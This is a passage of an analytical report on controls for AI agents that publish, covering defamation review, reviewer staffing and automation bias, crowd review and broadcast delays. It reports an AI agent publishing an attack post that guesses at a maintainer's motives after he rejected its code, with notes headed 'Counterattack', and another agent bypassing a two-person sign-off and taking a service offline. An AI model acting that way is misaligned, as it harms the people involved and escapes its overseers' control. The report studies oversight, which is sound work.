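The English public-interest defence can protect a statement the publisher cannot prove. The statement must be on a matter of public interest, or part of something that is, and the publisher must have reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The official notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* divide the second requirement into what the defendant believed at the time and whether that belief was reasonable in all the circumstances. Courts must make allowance for editorial judgement, but Channel 4 thinks the defence is unlikely to succeed if the publisher never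 asked the subject for a response.

In the Clarke case, the judge found that Katharine Viner, the *Guardian*'s editor-in-chief, had decided to publish and honestly believed that publishing was in the public interest. To decide whether her belief was reasonable, the judge considered the steps taken to verify the article, Clarke's opportunity to comment, and the article's tone and presentation. Wiggin, the *Guardian*'s law firm in the case, attributes the newspaper's success on this point to records made at the time, corroboration, and giving Clarke a chance to reply.

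A person who reviews an agent's posts can take Viner's role, but needs their own reasons for approving them. Because a click on "approve" doesn't record those reasons, the reviewer should add a sentence or two to the log before the release of any accusation, explaining why the public needs to know and what makes the claim believable.

The Act's one exception to the need to verify covers accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute involving the claimant. For these, the court must disregard the publisher's failure to check whether the accusation was true. The exception might cover an agent's neutral summary of both sides of a planning dispute, provided somebody at the operator held the necessary belief. MJ Rathbun's post fits the exception badly because the agent was writing about its own dispute.

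The lawyer can now decide what to do with each passage:

- Cut an allegation that nothing supports.
- Soften wording that goes further than the evidence.
- Hold the draft if a document or a reply could settle the matter.
- Publish what remains.

Softening a statement means claiming less. "Police have charged her with theft" is a weaker claim than "she stole the money", and a court record can confirm it. Adding "allegedly" to "she stole the money" leaves nearly the same accusation.

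### The MJ Rathbun post, line by line

The title of the attack named Shambaugh, so the subject is obvious. A reviewer might summarise its meaning as "a maintainer abused his position to reject good code out of prejudice and insecurity". The table applies the rest of the procedure to short phrases quoted on The Shamblog. The third column draws on the agent's own accounts of its work, including *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), which it posted the same day.

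| Phrase | Kind of statement | What the agent had to go on | What a reviewer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not because it broke anything" | Fact | Its final version had passed the project's automated tests | Publish |
| "AI agents aren't welcome contributors" | Fact about what Shambaugh decided | His comment that the issue was "intended for human contributors" | Soften: quote the comment and mention the project's policy |
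| "It threatened him" | Guess at motive | Nothing | Cut |
| "what's my value?" | Invented thought, in quotation marks | Nothing | Cut |
| "He hid comments from other bots" | Fact | Nothing listed in its account | Hold until somebody checks the project's records |
| "his little fiefdom" | Insulting opinion | The closed code change | Cut |
| "It's insecurity, plain and simple" | Guess at motive, put as a certainty | Nothing | Cut |
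| "based on prejudice" | Opinion that may imply facts | One refusal of machine-written code | Soften: say the agent disagrees with the policy |

The first phrase is accurate but incomplete. The agent had admitted the day before, in *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), that its first version replaced 52 pieces of code in 20 files and failed the automated tests almost immediately. The version that passed made nine replacements in four files. A reviewer might let the sentence stand, since the failure wasn't the reason for the refusal, but the omission is a reason to check the post's other claims about the quality of the code.

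The guesses about motive are harder to classify. They follow the words "Here's what I think actually happened", which make them look like the open speculation that American courts usually protect, but "plain and simple" presents the last guess as a certainty. A reviewer can cut the guesses without predicting how a court would rule, because no reader could check them and the agent's complaint about the refusal doesn't depend on them.

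A line-by-line reading can miss omitted context, and the charge of hypocrisy is the best example. The agent found that Shambaugh had contributed at least seven performance improvements, and complained that the project had accepted his 25% speed-up but closed the agent's 36% one. The 36% figure matches the agent's reported fall from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. But Shambaugh had discovered the speed-up that the agent submitted, described the solution and run the benchmarks. He then left the code for a newcomer to write, although writing it himself would have been quicker. The agent had read the issue and could presumably see who wrote it. With that context, the comparison no longer suggests that he was keeping such work for himself.

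Asking Shambaugh would have revealed this. The agent's account of its two hours of work includes research into his contributions, but no attempt to get his side. It published the post, then tagged him in a comment linking to it. Its list of next steps began with watching whether he "responds or doubles down". In a later apology, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), the agent wrote that it should have asked for clarification.

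Colón and colleagues also tell lawyers to look for bias in a reporter's notes and emails, because the other side may obtain them in a lawsuit. The agent's account has a section headed "Counterattack" and lists "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. A reviewer who saw such notes would have good reason to stop the whole post, so the release service should show the agent's working notes alongside any draft that criticises a person.

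An acceptable version of the complaint could have been short: "Matplotlib closed my code change because it had reserved the issue for human contributors. I think projects should judge code on its merits." This version contains one fact, one opinion based on it, and no accusations.

### What a program can do

A program can find names, flag accusations, and compare every quotation with the saved sources. The release service can also require the agent to attach the exact passage from its log that supports each negative statement about a person, and can hold the draft if any passage is missing. This requirement would have stopped the lines about hidden comments and insecurity, even if the program had no way to interpret the dispute.

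Once the program finds a name, it should apply this requirement to the whole post. Several of the worst lines about Shambaugh call him only "he" or "him", so a search for sentences containing his name would miss them. The program should also look for job titles and other descriptions that could identify somebody, though no program will catch every description that readers would recognize.

Requiring the agent to attach sources fails when a source is genuine but doesn't justify the conclusion. MJ Rathbun could have supplied a record for each speed-up in its post, and a claim checker would have confirmed both figures. The post was unfair because of what it left out, and detecting that omission would require knowing about Shambaugh's role and recognising why it mattered.

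Programs can also misread the context of a document. Longterm Wiki stores the text of the agent's apology under a summary that describes somebody's frustrations with Matplotlib's plotting commands. Software presumably wrote the summary from little more than the title. A checker that relied on it would conclude that the page was unrelated to a dispute.

Judging whether a source is credible often requires information from outside the text. A former business partner who alleges fraud may be the only witness to it, or may be trying to ruin a rival, and the same statement would fit either explanation. A model can list these possibilities for a reviewer, but somebody usually has to find another witness or talk to the source again to choose between them.

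A right of reply is easy to automate badly. A program can email the subject, wait 48 hours and add "did not respond", but the subject may take a machine-written accusation with a deadline for spam, so readers can infer very little from their silence. If the subject does reply, somebody has to consider the answer and be prepared to drop the story. An operator can have a model draft the request, but a named person should send it and read any reply.

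Current language models may do parts of a legal read well, but there is little public evidence either way. CaliberAI, an Irish company, sells software that flags potentially defamatory passages for editors, but no independent figures for its miss rate or false alarm rate appear to be public. There also appears to be no published study from 2025 or 2026 of how well general language models perform a libel read. Published rates for content filters and claim checkers don't fill this gap, because they measure how well those tools judge whether a post breaks a platform's rules or matches a source.

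An operator can run a small test before buying or building such a tool. A media lawyer could prepare 50 drafts with serious problems and 50 harmless ones that also mention real people. The bad drafts should include unnamed but identifiable people, misleading combinations of words and pictures, and true statements that leave out something important. If the tool catches 45 of the 50 bad drafts, its true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. That is good enough for sorting a reviewer's queue, but not for releasing everything the tool passes, since it could be missing more than one bad draft in five.

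### A rule against original accusations

A simpler approach, which avoids most of these judgements, is to bar the agent from originating allegations about identifiable people. The release service holds every accusation unless the agent took it from a type of official document that the operator has approved. User messages do not count as sources, because anybody could then supply an accusation for the agent to repeat, as users did with Grok in August 2026. This rule would have stopped the attack on Shambaugh but not the two-sentence complaint.

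Under this rule an agent could still draft a report that a court had convicted somebody or that an inspector had closed a restaurant. In England, privilege can cover fair and accurate summaries of documents that a court in any country makes available and of notices that any government issues to inform the public. A person should still approve each report, because the agent may have confused two people with the same name or missed that prosecutors later dropped the charges.

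The rule does little harm to investigations like the *Guardian*'s, which depend on people persuading witnesses to talk and on editors who can explain why they believed them. It does more harm when the evidence of wrongdoing lies in public records that nobody has time to read. Suppose an agent compares the declared interests of 10,000 officials with a company register, and 50 of them have hidden a directorship. If the agent finds all 50 but wrongly matches 1% of the others, perhaps because they share a name with a director, it would accuse about 150 people, about 100 of them innocent.

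Under the rule, the agent can still search and send the 150 names to a reporter, who would need about four weeks to check them at an hour each. A newsroom that can't spare a reporter for that long will miss some true stories, which is a loss to the public. But publishing the whole list would accuse two innocent officials for every guilty one.

Neutral wording can still imply wrongdoing. An agent could write only that a company register lists an official as a director and that the official's declaration doesn't mention the company. Readers would conclude that the official had hidden something, and a lawyer would judge the post by that meaning.

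Extending the rule to companies would do more harm, because it would prevent an agent from publishing critical product reviews or safety warnings. But publishing claims about companies can also carry a large legal risk. The American broadcaster ABC paid at least $177 million in 2017 to settle a claim over its reports on a beef product that critics called "pink slime". An operator could reasonably let an agent publish opinions about products if it includes the facts behind each one, and have a person review any claim of danger or dishonesty before release.

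For public records, the agent can often publish a total while a reporter checks the names. A statement such as "About 150 of 10,000 declarations may not match the company register" alerts the public to a possible problem without accusing anyone in particular. But the operator should avoid breaking the total down too far. If the agent reported that four of the five members of a village council had mismatched declarations, everyone in the village would know whom it meant.

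## What human reviewers can handle

Most of the controls described so far send the difficult drafts to a person. That person may miss problems, partly because an agent can write far faster than anyone can read, and partly because attention fades when nearly every draft is fine.

### Staffing a full review

Grok's 4.6 million images in 11 days, or about 290 a minute, are an extreme case. The number of people reviewing at any moment has to be:

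images per minute × minutes per image

At ten seconds an image, that comes to 48 people working without a break. Reviewers take breaks and consult colleagues, so a sensible plan has them reviewing for about 80% of a shift. One employee also might work only 35 of the 168 hours in a week.

| | Ten seconds an image | Three minutes an image |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing at any moment | 48 | about 870 |
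| On shift at 80% occupancy | 61 | about 1,090 |
| Staff to cover every hour of the week | about 290 | about 5,200 |
| Wages per image at $30 an hour | $0.10 | $1.88 |

These figures leave out holidays, sick leave and managers. In ten seconds, a reviewer can see that someone in a picture is barely dressed but can't find out whether that person consented.

Text usually takes longer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) timed people checking single facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles. A correct judgement took 25 to 46 seconds on average, depending on what the person had to read. At that rate, a post with five such claims would take two to four minutes.

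A review team large enough for the average rate can also fall behind at peak times. Grok produced an average of about 340 images a minute over the nine busiest days, and 61 people can review at most 366 a minute. If Grok had produced 500 a minute for an hour, about 8,000 images would have been waiting for review at the end of it.

Few operators face anything like this. If an agent posts 48 times a day, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each post can read them all in less than two and a half hours.

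### Why waiting times rise so steeply

Drafts arrive irregularly, so they can pile up even when the reviewer has enough time on average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the review of AI drafts as a queue with random arrivals. For one reviewer, their formula gives:

average wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average review time

Here *ρ* is occupancy, the share of the reviewer's time spent on drafts, and *c*² measures how much review times vary. The table assumes an average review time of three minutes and a *c*² of one.

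| Drafts an hour | Occupancy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 19.8 | 99% | about 5 hours |

A reviewer can clear a backlog only in the time left over from new drafts. A reviewer who can handle 20 drafts an hour and receives 16 needs two and a half hours to work off a burst of ten extra drafts. If 19 arrive each hour, the same burst takes ten hours. For this reviewer, going from 18 drafts an hour to 19 more than doubles the wait. If more than 20 arrive each hour, the queue grows until somebody intervenes.

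A few slow drafts can lengthen the wait as much as a high workload does. Suppose 95% of drafts take one minute to review and the other 5% take 41 minutes, perhaps because the reviewer has to phone someone. The average review still takes three minutes, but at 80% occupancy the wait rises from 12 minutes to 57. Accusations and other slow cases should therefore have their own queue and, if possible, their own reviewer. A large team sharing one queue can run closer to full occupancy because, with dozens of reviewers, someone is usually about to finish.

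Reviewers can also shorten a queue by reading less carefully. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can be rational, because time spent on one draft delays all the others. In their model, congested reviewers let more low- and medium-risk drafts through unchecked and spend less time on the rest.

The model assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with reading time, but never below the share of errors that reading alone can't reveal. Suppose that share is 10% and each half-minute of reading halves the chance of missing any other error. A three-minute review would then miss about 11% of errors, and a ten-second review about 81%. Reviewers can keep a queue short by rushing, so a short queue isn't evidence that the review works.

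### How carefully people check AI output

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it persists with new AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from missing problems that the software did not flag. A reviewer of an agent's posts can make either mistake, for example by accepting a claim that a checker wrongly marked "supported" or by overlooking an accusation that no filter caught.

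The largest recent test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

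The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, which probably made them less careful. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the requests with its classifier, and it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in this experiment. These limitations seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

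In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier figure from Anthropic of 93%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read a plan more closely than a single command. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan.

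A medical experiment by Biro and colleagues comes closer to reviewing posts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and that four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with an error adequately, yet 75% of the group considered the drafts safe. With so few participants, a failure rate of 14 in 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about half to nearly nine-tenths.

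Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots clinicians used few of the AI drafts and needed to edit nearly all of them before sending. The edits show that clinicians read the drafts, but they may still have missed some errors.

Errors were also fairly common in the Biro experiment, appearing in more than one in five drafts. Research on visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, has long found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In the earlier example of a filter that checks 100,000 posts a day, only one in 23 held posts was bad.

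Careless reviewers can release most of the bad posts that such a filter catches. The filter held 90 of the 100 bad posts. A reviewer who recognised 80% of those would stop 72, so 28 bad posts would reach the public. A reviewer with the Claude Code testers' catch rate of 13.6% would stop only 12 and let 88 reach the public. Automatically blocking every held post would let only ten through, but it would also block nearly 2,000 good posts a day. The testers' rate may not apply to posts, which differ from commands, but it is low enough that an operator should measure its reviewers' catch rate before letting them overrule a filter.

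### Improving the review

Some of the best evidence supports showing sources beside claims. Irons and colleagues split 162 members of the public into three equal groups. Each person judged 15 answers about science articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that a search program had matched to the answer, and the third saw an AI's explanation. The error rates below are calculated from the paper's acceptance and accuracy figures.

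| What the reviewer saw | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | about 26% | about 9% | 46 |
| Three matching passages | about 19% | about 16% | 33 |
| AI explanation | about 60% | about 2% | 25 |

People who saw the model's explanation were much worse at spotting wrong answers than people who saw the full article (by 1.18 standard deviations) or the passages (by 1.78). The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a neutral explanation might do less harm. For answers that summarised a longer stretch of text, people with the full article did somewhat better than those with passages, though the difference could be due to chance.

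The release service can show each claim next to the source passage logged for it, with a link to the full source. It should leave out any argument from the agent that the draft is sound. Reviewers should read the agent's working notes only after they have read the sources.

Planted drafts can test reviewers as well as filters. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends doing this under the reviewers' normal workload, though the recommendation is not based on a trial. Small samples give imprecise results. Reviewers who catch 16 of 20 planted drafts could have a true catch rate anywhere from 56% to 94%. A larger sample would narrow that range, but at five planted drafts a week, reaching 100 takes nearly five months. Planting also makes bad drafts less rare, which may help keep reviewers alert.

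Only indirect evidence supports requiring reviewers to give a reason for each approval. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to make their own decision before seeing it. The release service can copy this by hiding the filters' verdicts until the reviewer has decided. If the form accepts "looks fine", reviewers will soon write little else, so a written reason probably helps only if they have to read the draft to supply it. For example, the form could require the passage that supports the draft's most damaging claim.

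The evidence for limiting how many items a reviewer handles per hour is somewhat better. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of patent examiners, who get less time per application after certain promotions. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which a program that sends a reviewer 500 requests a day can give worse protection than one that sends five, because the reviewer starts approving by habit.

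A reviewer who takes three minutes per draft and spends 80% of the time reviewing can handle 16 drafts an hour. Once a reviewer reaches that limit, the release service should slow the agent down or discard its least important drafts. The operator also has to decide what deserves attention. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the classifier approve all his coding commands but personally reads each code review that Claude writes for other teams.

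Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and the system has to enforce their refusals. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 incidents involving AI agents, describes how Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access, bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. In a release service, a refused draft should stay unpublished unless a named manager overrules the reviewer, and a draft that nobody reads in time should expire.

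### The reviewer as scapegoat

Some critics argue that a reviewer without time or power does nothing except absorb blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the problem as a condition for meaningful review:

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

Reviewers can properly review every output only if the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review takes does not exceed the reviewers' available time. When an organisation persistently exceeds this limit, its oversight becomes nominal, but its reviewers can still be held accountable for the errors.

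If Grok's two or three safety staff had each looked at six images a minute, they could have checked at most about 6% of its output, and only while they were all at work. Making them responsible for approving every image would have shifted the blame to them but changed very little of what X published.

The objection is a good reason to reject arrangements of that kind, but not to reject all human review. An operator can work out both sides of the condition before it hires anybody. Once reviewers start work, it can check the log to see how long they spend on each draft, how many planted errors they catch, and whether the drafts they refuse stay unpublished. An operator that fails these tests should stop calling its process human review, and either cut the agent's output or rely on other controls.

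Part of the objection applies even to a well-staffed team. A junior employee may hesitate to block a post that the boss wants, regardless of the rules. Decisions about accusations should therefore go to someone senior enough to refuse, and reviewers' performance targets shouldn't reward speed.

### Sampling, and approving a template or topic

Reviewing a random sample of posts takes far less time than reviewing them all and shows how common errors are, but it prevents hardly any of them. It suits agents whose individual mistakes do little harm, and it can reveal a systematic failure quickly. Someone at xAI could have looked at 100 random images in 17 minutes. If 65% of the images were sexualised, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, that sample would almost certainly have put the share between half and three-quarters. Finding rare material takes longer. About one in 200 images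 likely showed sexualised children, so a reviewer would have needed to look at about 590 images, which would take 100 minutes, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Sampling works best when it can trigger an automatic stop. Suppose an agent publishes five posts a minute, reviewers see a random 5% of them, and a faulty update makes one post in five bad. On average, a reviewer would see the first bad post after 20 minutes, by which time the agent would have published about 20 bad posts. Without the sample, the operator might wait hours for a complaint.

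Items for human review have to be selected at random. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a hospital pilot in which 31 physicians used AI to draft 7,545 clinic notes and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%. They looked for four types of error and rated the potential harm of each from 0 to 5, a method that would also suit posts. But the release service should choose which items to rate, because reviewers may pick the worst ones or the shortest.

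Approving a template saves the most time. The Associated Press published 3,000 earnings stories a quarter in 2015. Reading that many at three minutes each would take 150 hours, while an editor could examine the template and its likely failures in a day or two. Approving a topic saves as much time but gives less control, because the agent still chooses the words. An operator might reasonably approve "river levels", since little that could be said about them would hurt anyone, but approving "local politics" would let the agent say nearly anything. Approving a detailed plan for a series of posts, with the claims and sources listed, is a useful compromise, and the 39% rejection rate for Claude's plans is some evidence that people would read it.

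### Review by many outsiders

X's Community Notes relies on volunteers instead of employed reviewers. They propose short notes that add context to posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI agents have been able to propose notes too, and their notes need the same human ratings before the public sees them.

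Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains the main scoring formula, which predicts each rating as:

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

The first term is the average rating, the second is the rater's generosity, and the third is the note's helpfulness. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's, so it accounts for most of the praise that comes from one political side. To appear, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and must meet several other conditions. The algorithm pulls that score towards zero, as if every note started with about nine ratings of zero. A note whose ratings average 0.8 after adjusting for the other terms needs nine ratings to reach 0.40, while one that averages 0.5 needs 36.

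Miller, Baxter and colleagues work on Community Notes at X's parent company. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), they report that their own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings. It saves ratings partly by deleting notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. The number of notes shown each day, from people and AI together, rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined.

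X also limits how much an agent can write based on how raters judge its notes. A new AI writer has to pass automatic quality checks on 50 notes before volunteers see any of its work. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Any operator could copy this rule and let an agent draft more only when reviewers accept more of its drafts.

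Independent results are less clear. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker counted only volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21, compared with 0.18 for human notes). The difference in how many AI and human notes would have appeared based on those ratings was too small to rule out chance.

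The process is slow and rejects most of the notes it receives. Laprevotte reports that about 9% of all notes appear, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most misleading posts are well past their peak. Meta shows 6% of the notes in its own version. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that approval takes an average of 21.7 hours from when a note is written, but the median is 6.2 hours, so a minority of very slow notes accounts for much of the average delay.

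Many notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte identified 152,749 older notes whose ratings were good enough but too few, and 44% of them received no further ratings from established volunteers after the first day. AI writers make this shortage of raters worse unless they are selective, because they add notes much faster than X can add volunteers. Laprevotte's proposed new scoring rule would publish more notes, but only about an hour sooner at the median.

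Few operators could recruit such a crowd, and the delay rules out crowd review for replies or storm warnings. It suits explanations that stay useful for days and do no harm if they never appear. It is a poor check for defamation, since people on both political sides can believe the same false accusation. The volunteers also read each note before X approves it, so a defamatory note has already reached them by the time they reject it.

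## Delaying live output long enough to stop it

Community Notes takes hours to judge a note, which is too slow for live radio, where a harmful sentence is over in about ten seconds. Broadcasters use a broadcast delay, transmitting a live event seconds or more after it happens so that somebody can cut material first. The operator of an AI presenter can do the same, but it is usually better to check the presenter's words as text before anyone hears them.

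### The buffer and the dump button

A delay unit stores the programme in a memory buffer, which takes in new sound while sending the oldest sound to the transmitter. If the buffer holds seven seconds, the audience hears everything seven seconds late. A producer listens to the studio without the delay and presses a "dump" button if they hear something unacceptable. The unit then discards the stored sound before it airs.

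Radio World's *Find the Time to Save the Fine*, an equipment guide from the 2000s, describes a unit that can discard anything from one second of sound to the whole buffer. Another button deletes sound only while the producer holds it down, which often makes a neater cut. The audience hears the programme skip forward, or a jingle, station announcement or bleep over the gap.

Dumping the whole buffer brings the programme back to real time, so a second outburst would go straight to air. The station has to rebuild the delay. A simple unit plays a few seconds of filler while the buffer refills. A more advanced one slows the programme slightly, so it falls behind the studio without listeners noticing. At 2% below normal speed, rebuilding seven seconds takes almost six minutes. A producer can keep some protection by dumping only half the buffer, provided that half contains the whole remark.

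### Why Fox still aired expletives

Fox broadcast swearing by Cher at the 2002 Billboard Music Awards and by Nicole Richie at the 2003 ceremony. According to TV Technology's *The Cost of Delay*, the US Federal Communications Commission acknowledged that Fox had used a five-second delay both times, but judged the network's precautions insufficient. The Commission also accepted that no delay system is foolproof.

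In 2003 the delay blocked one expletive but missed two others seconds later. The networks told the Commission in *Joint Comments of Fox Television Stations, Inc., CBS Broadcasting Inc., NBC Universal* (2006) that a delay depends on people pressing a button quickly, and that "human error is inevitable". During one delayed concert, a trained employee made the opposite mistake and cut part of a song for fear of an expletive that nobody had sung.

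The networks were arguing against fines, so they had a reason to make the task sound hard. Their examples are still believable, since each describes a failure by their own staff. In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the Commission's findings against Fox because the Commission had not given fair notice of its stricter policy. The ruling therefore didn't settle how good a delay has to be.

Staff accounted for most of the cost. Fox's head of engineering estimated that delay equipment for 35 local stations would cost $3.5 million and last five years, and that two people at the controls of each station would cost $16 million a year in total. That is about $20,000 a year per station for equipment and $457,000 for staff. Equipment makers told TV Technology that most stations didn't need dedicated staff, because one employee could do several jobs. That would be cheaper, but an employee with other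 work is more likely to miss a word.

### Glastonbury, June 2025

The BBC's live stream from the Glastonbury festival went wrong even though staff noticed the problem. The punk duo Bob Vylan led a chant of "death, death to the IDF", meaning the Israeli military, and the singer verbally abused a record company boss he had worked for. The BBC had rated Bob Vylan one of seven high-risk acts but, IBC reports, decided before the festival that warnings on the live stream would be enough without a delay.

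Tim Davie, then the BBC's director-general, explained the decision to Parliament in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). The team had held back only the rap group Kneecap's set, to release it on demand. Experienced staff watched Bob Vylan's performance, classed it as a matter of harm and offence, and put up warnings, but didn't use their power to pull the stream.

BBC News' *BBC staff at Glastonbury had power to cut Vylan feed* reports that the BBC had 550 people at the festival. Davie confirmed that some of them, though he did not say how many, had authority to cut the stream "after appropriate consideration" and could get advice from colleagues elsewhere. In comments to the Daily Telegraph repeated by The Journal, one BBC insider said that the most senior person on the stream could have cut away, and another said that it was less simple than pressing a button.

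Davie told the committee that, with hindsight, he wished the BBC had used a delay. It might have helped, but staff had already recognised a problem and chosen to respond with a warning, so a delay alone would have given them longer to make the same choice. They also needed to agree beforehand on what must always be cut, such as a call for anyone's death. The person operating the delay could then have cut the broadcast without consulting anybody.

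Ng's *BBC ‘needs to get a grip quicker’ after controversies* reported in July 2025 that the BBC would no longer broadcast high-risk performances live. Davie told the committee in September that such acts would go out on a delay. The BBC also planned to send editorial policy advisers to future festivals.

BBC News' *BBC partly upholds complaints over Bob Vylan set* reports that the BBC's complaints unit found the stream broke the broadcaster's rules on harm and offence, but not those on impartiality or incitement to crime.

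Ofcom has published no finding on who should have cut the stream. Its chief executive said in July 2025 that the BBC needed to "get a grip quicker" after such controversies. In a reply dated 6 January, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom declined to confirm or deny that it held any documents about whether to open a formal investigation.

### The BAFTAs, February 2026

The BBC broadcast the BAFTA film awards on 22 February 2026 with a two-hour delay, but the broadcast still included a racial slur. John Davidson, a campaigner with Tourette syndrome, had shouted it involuntarily while the actors Michael B. Jordan and Delroy Lindo were presenting an award. The BBC team at the event did not hear it, according to a letter from Davie described in TheWrap's *BBC Director General Explains How ‘Sinners’ Slur Made It Into BAFTAs Broadcast*.

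Within ten minutes Davidson shouted a similar slur while Wunmi Mosaku was accepting an award, and the editors cut that one. According to Davie's letter, quoted in The A.V. Club's *BBC head offers explanation for how N-word made it to air*, reports of a slur soon reached the editing truck, including one from BAFTA. The editors thought these reports were about the slur they had just removed, so they did not look for another.

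The recording stayed on iPlayer, the BBC's streaming service, until the next morning. TheWrap's *BAFTAs N-Word Incident Deemed a ‘Clear Breach’ of BBC Editorial Standards* reports that this was partly because staff at the event were confused about whether the word was audible on the recording. The complaints unit found that the BBC had breached its standards, and RTÉ's *BBC breached editorial standards with BAFTA slur broadcast* reports that the unit considered the breach unintentional.

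Ofcom had received 129 complaints by 2 March, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated 30 March. It held no findings of its own and had closed the complaints because viewers must normally complete the BBC's complaints process first.

Two hours was plenty of time to make the cut, but the editors needed to know which moment each report referred to. With time codes, they would have seen at once that there were two slurs. An operator can avoid the same confusion by logging a number and a time for every sentence an AI presenter speaks, and asking anyone who reports a problem to quote one of them. If a report can't be matched to a sentence, somebody should search the whole programme before assuming an earlier cut dealt with it.

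### How long a delay has to be

To remove a passage completely, a human producer needs a delay of at least:

length of the passage + time to decide + time to press the button

The table assumes speech at 2.5 words a second and uses illustrative decision times.

| What the producer wants to remove | Length | Time to decide and act | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One swear word | 0.4 seconds | 2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
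| A 25-word accusation | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |
| The same accusation, after asking a colleague | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 70 seconds |
| The same accusation, after checking whether it is true | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | about 30 minutes |

A seven-second delay holds about 17 words. That is enough to catch a swear word, which needs no context. But suppose a caller tells a local station, "The treasurer of our village hall told everyone the roof money had been spent on repairs, but the truth is that he kept it himself." The sentence has 25 words and the accusation comes in the last three, so the words identifying the treasurer have already aired by the time the caller finishes.

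By the time the caller finishes, the audience has heard the first seven words. If the producer presses the button two seconds later, the audience has heard about 12 words, up to "the roof money had". The accusation stays off the air, but everyone in the village knows whom the caller was talking about and that the station cut the call when money came up. If the producer hesitates for seven seconds, the whole sentence goes out.

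A longer delay solves this problem but makes conversation with the audience harder. Callers have to turn their radios down because they would hear themselves late, and viewers who comment on a stream are responding to something that happened a minute ago. A delay of several minutes matters much less for a concert or an awards ceremony, since few viewers need to respond.

### Checking an AI speaker before it speaks

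Most AI presenters combine a language model that writes text with a speech program that reads it aloud. The model writes much faster than the speech program reads. At 50 words a second, which is realistic for a current model, the sentence about the treasurer takes half a second to write and ten seconds to say. A review program can therefore read the accusation at the end before the audience hears the first word.

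At the checking times *RealGuard* reports, holding the audio until the first sentence is complete and checked causes a short pause of roughly 0.6 seconds with Llama Guard 4 and 1.3 seconds with a guard model that reasons before it answers. Later sentences need no extra pause, because the program can check each one while the voice reads the previous one.

That leaves about ten seconds to check each later sentence, enough to run several filters and compare any claim with the sources in the release service's log. A check that takes a minute per claim is still too slow for a conversation. But a presenter who only reads the news or introduces records isn't answering anybody, so the operator can have the whole script written an hour ahead and send the difficult passages to a person. At 250 words a minute, a person can read the script for an hour of continuous speech in 36 minutes.

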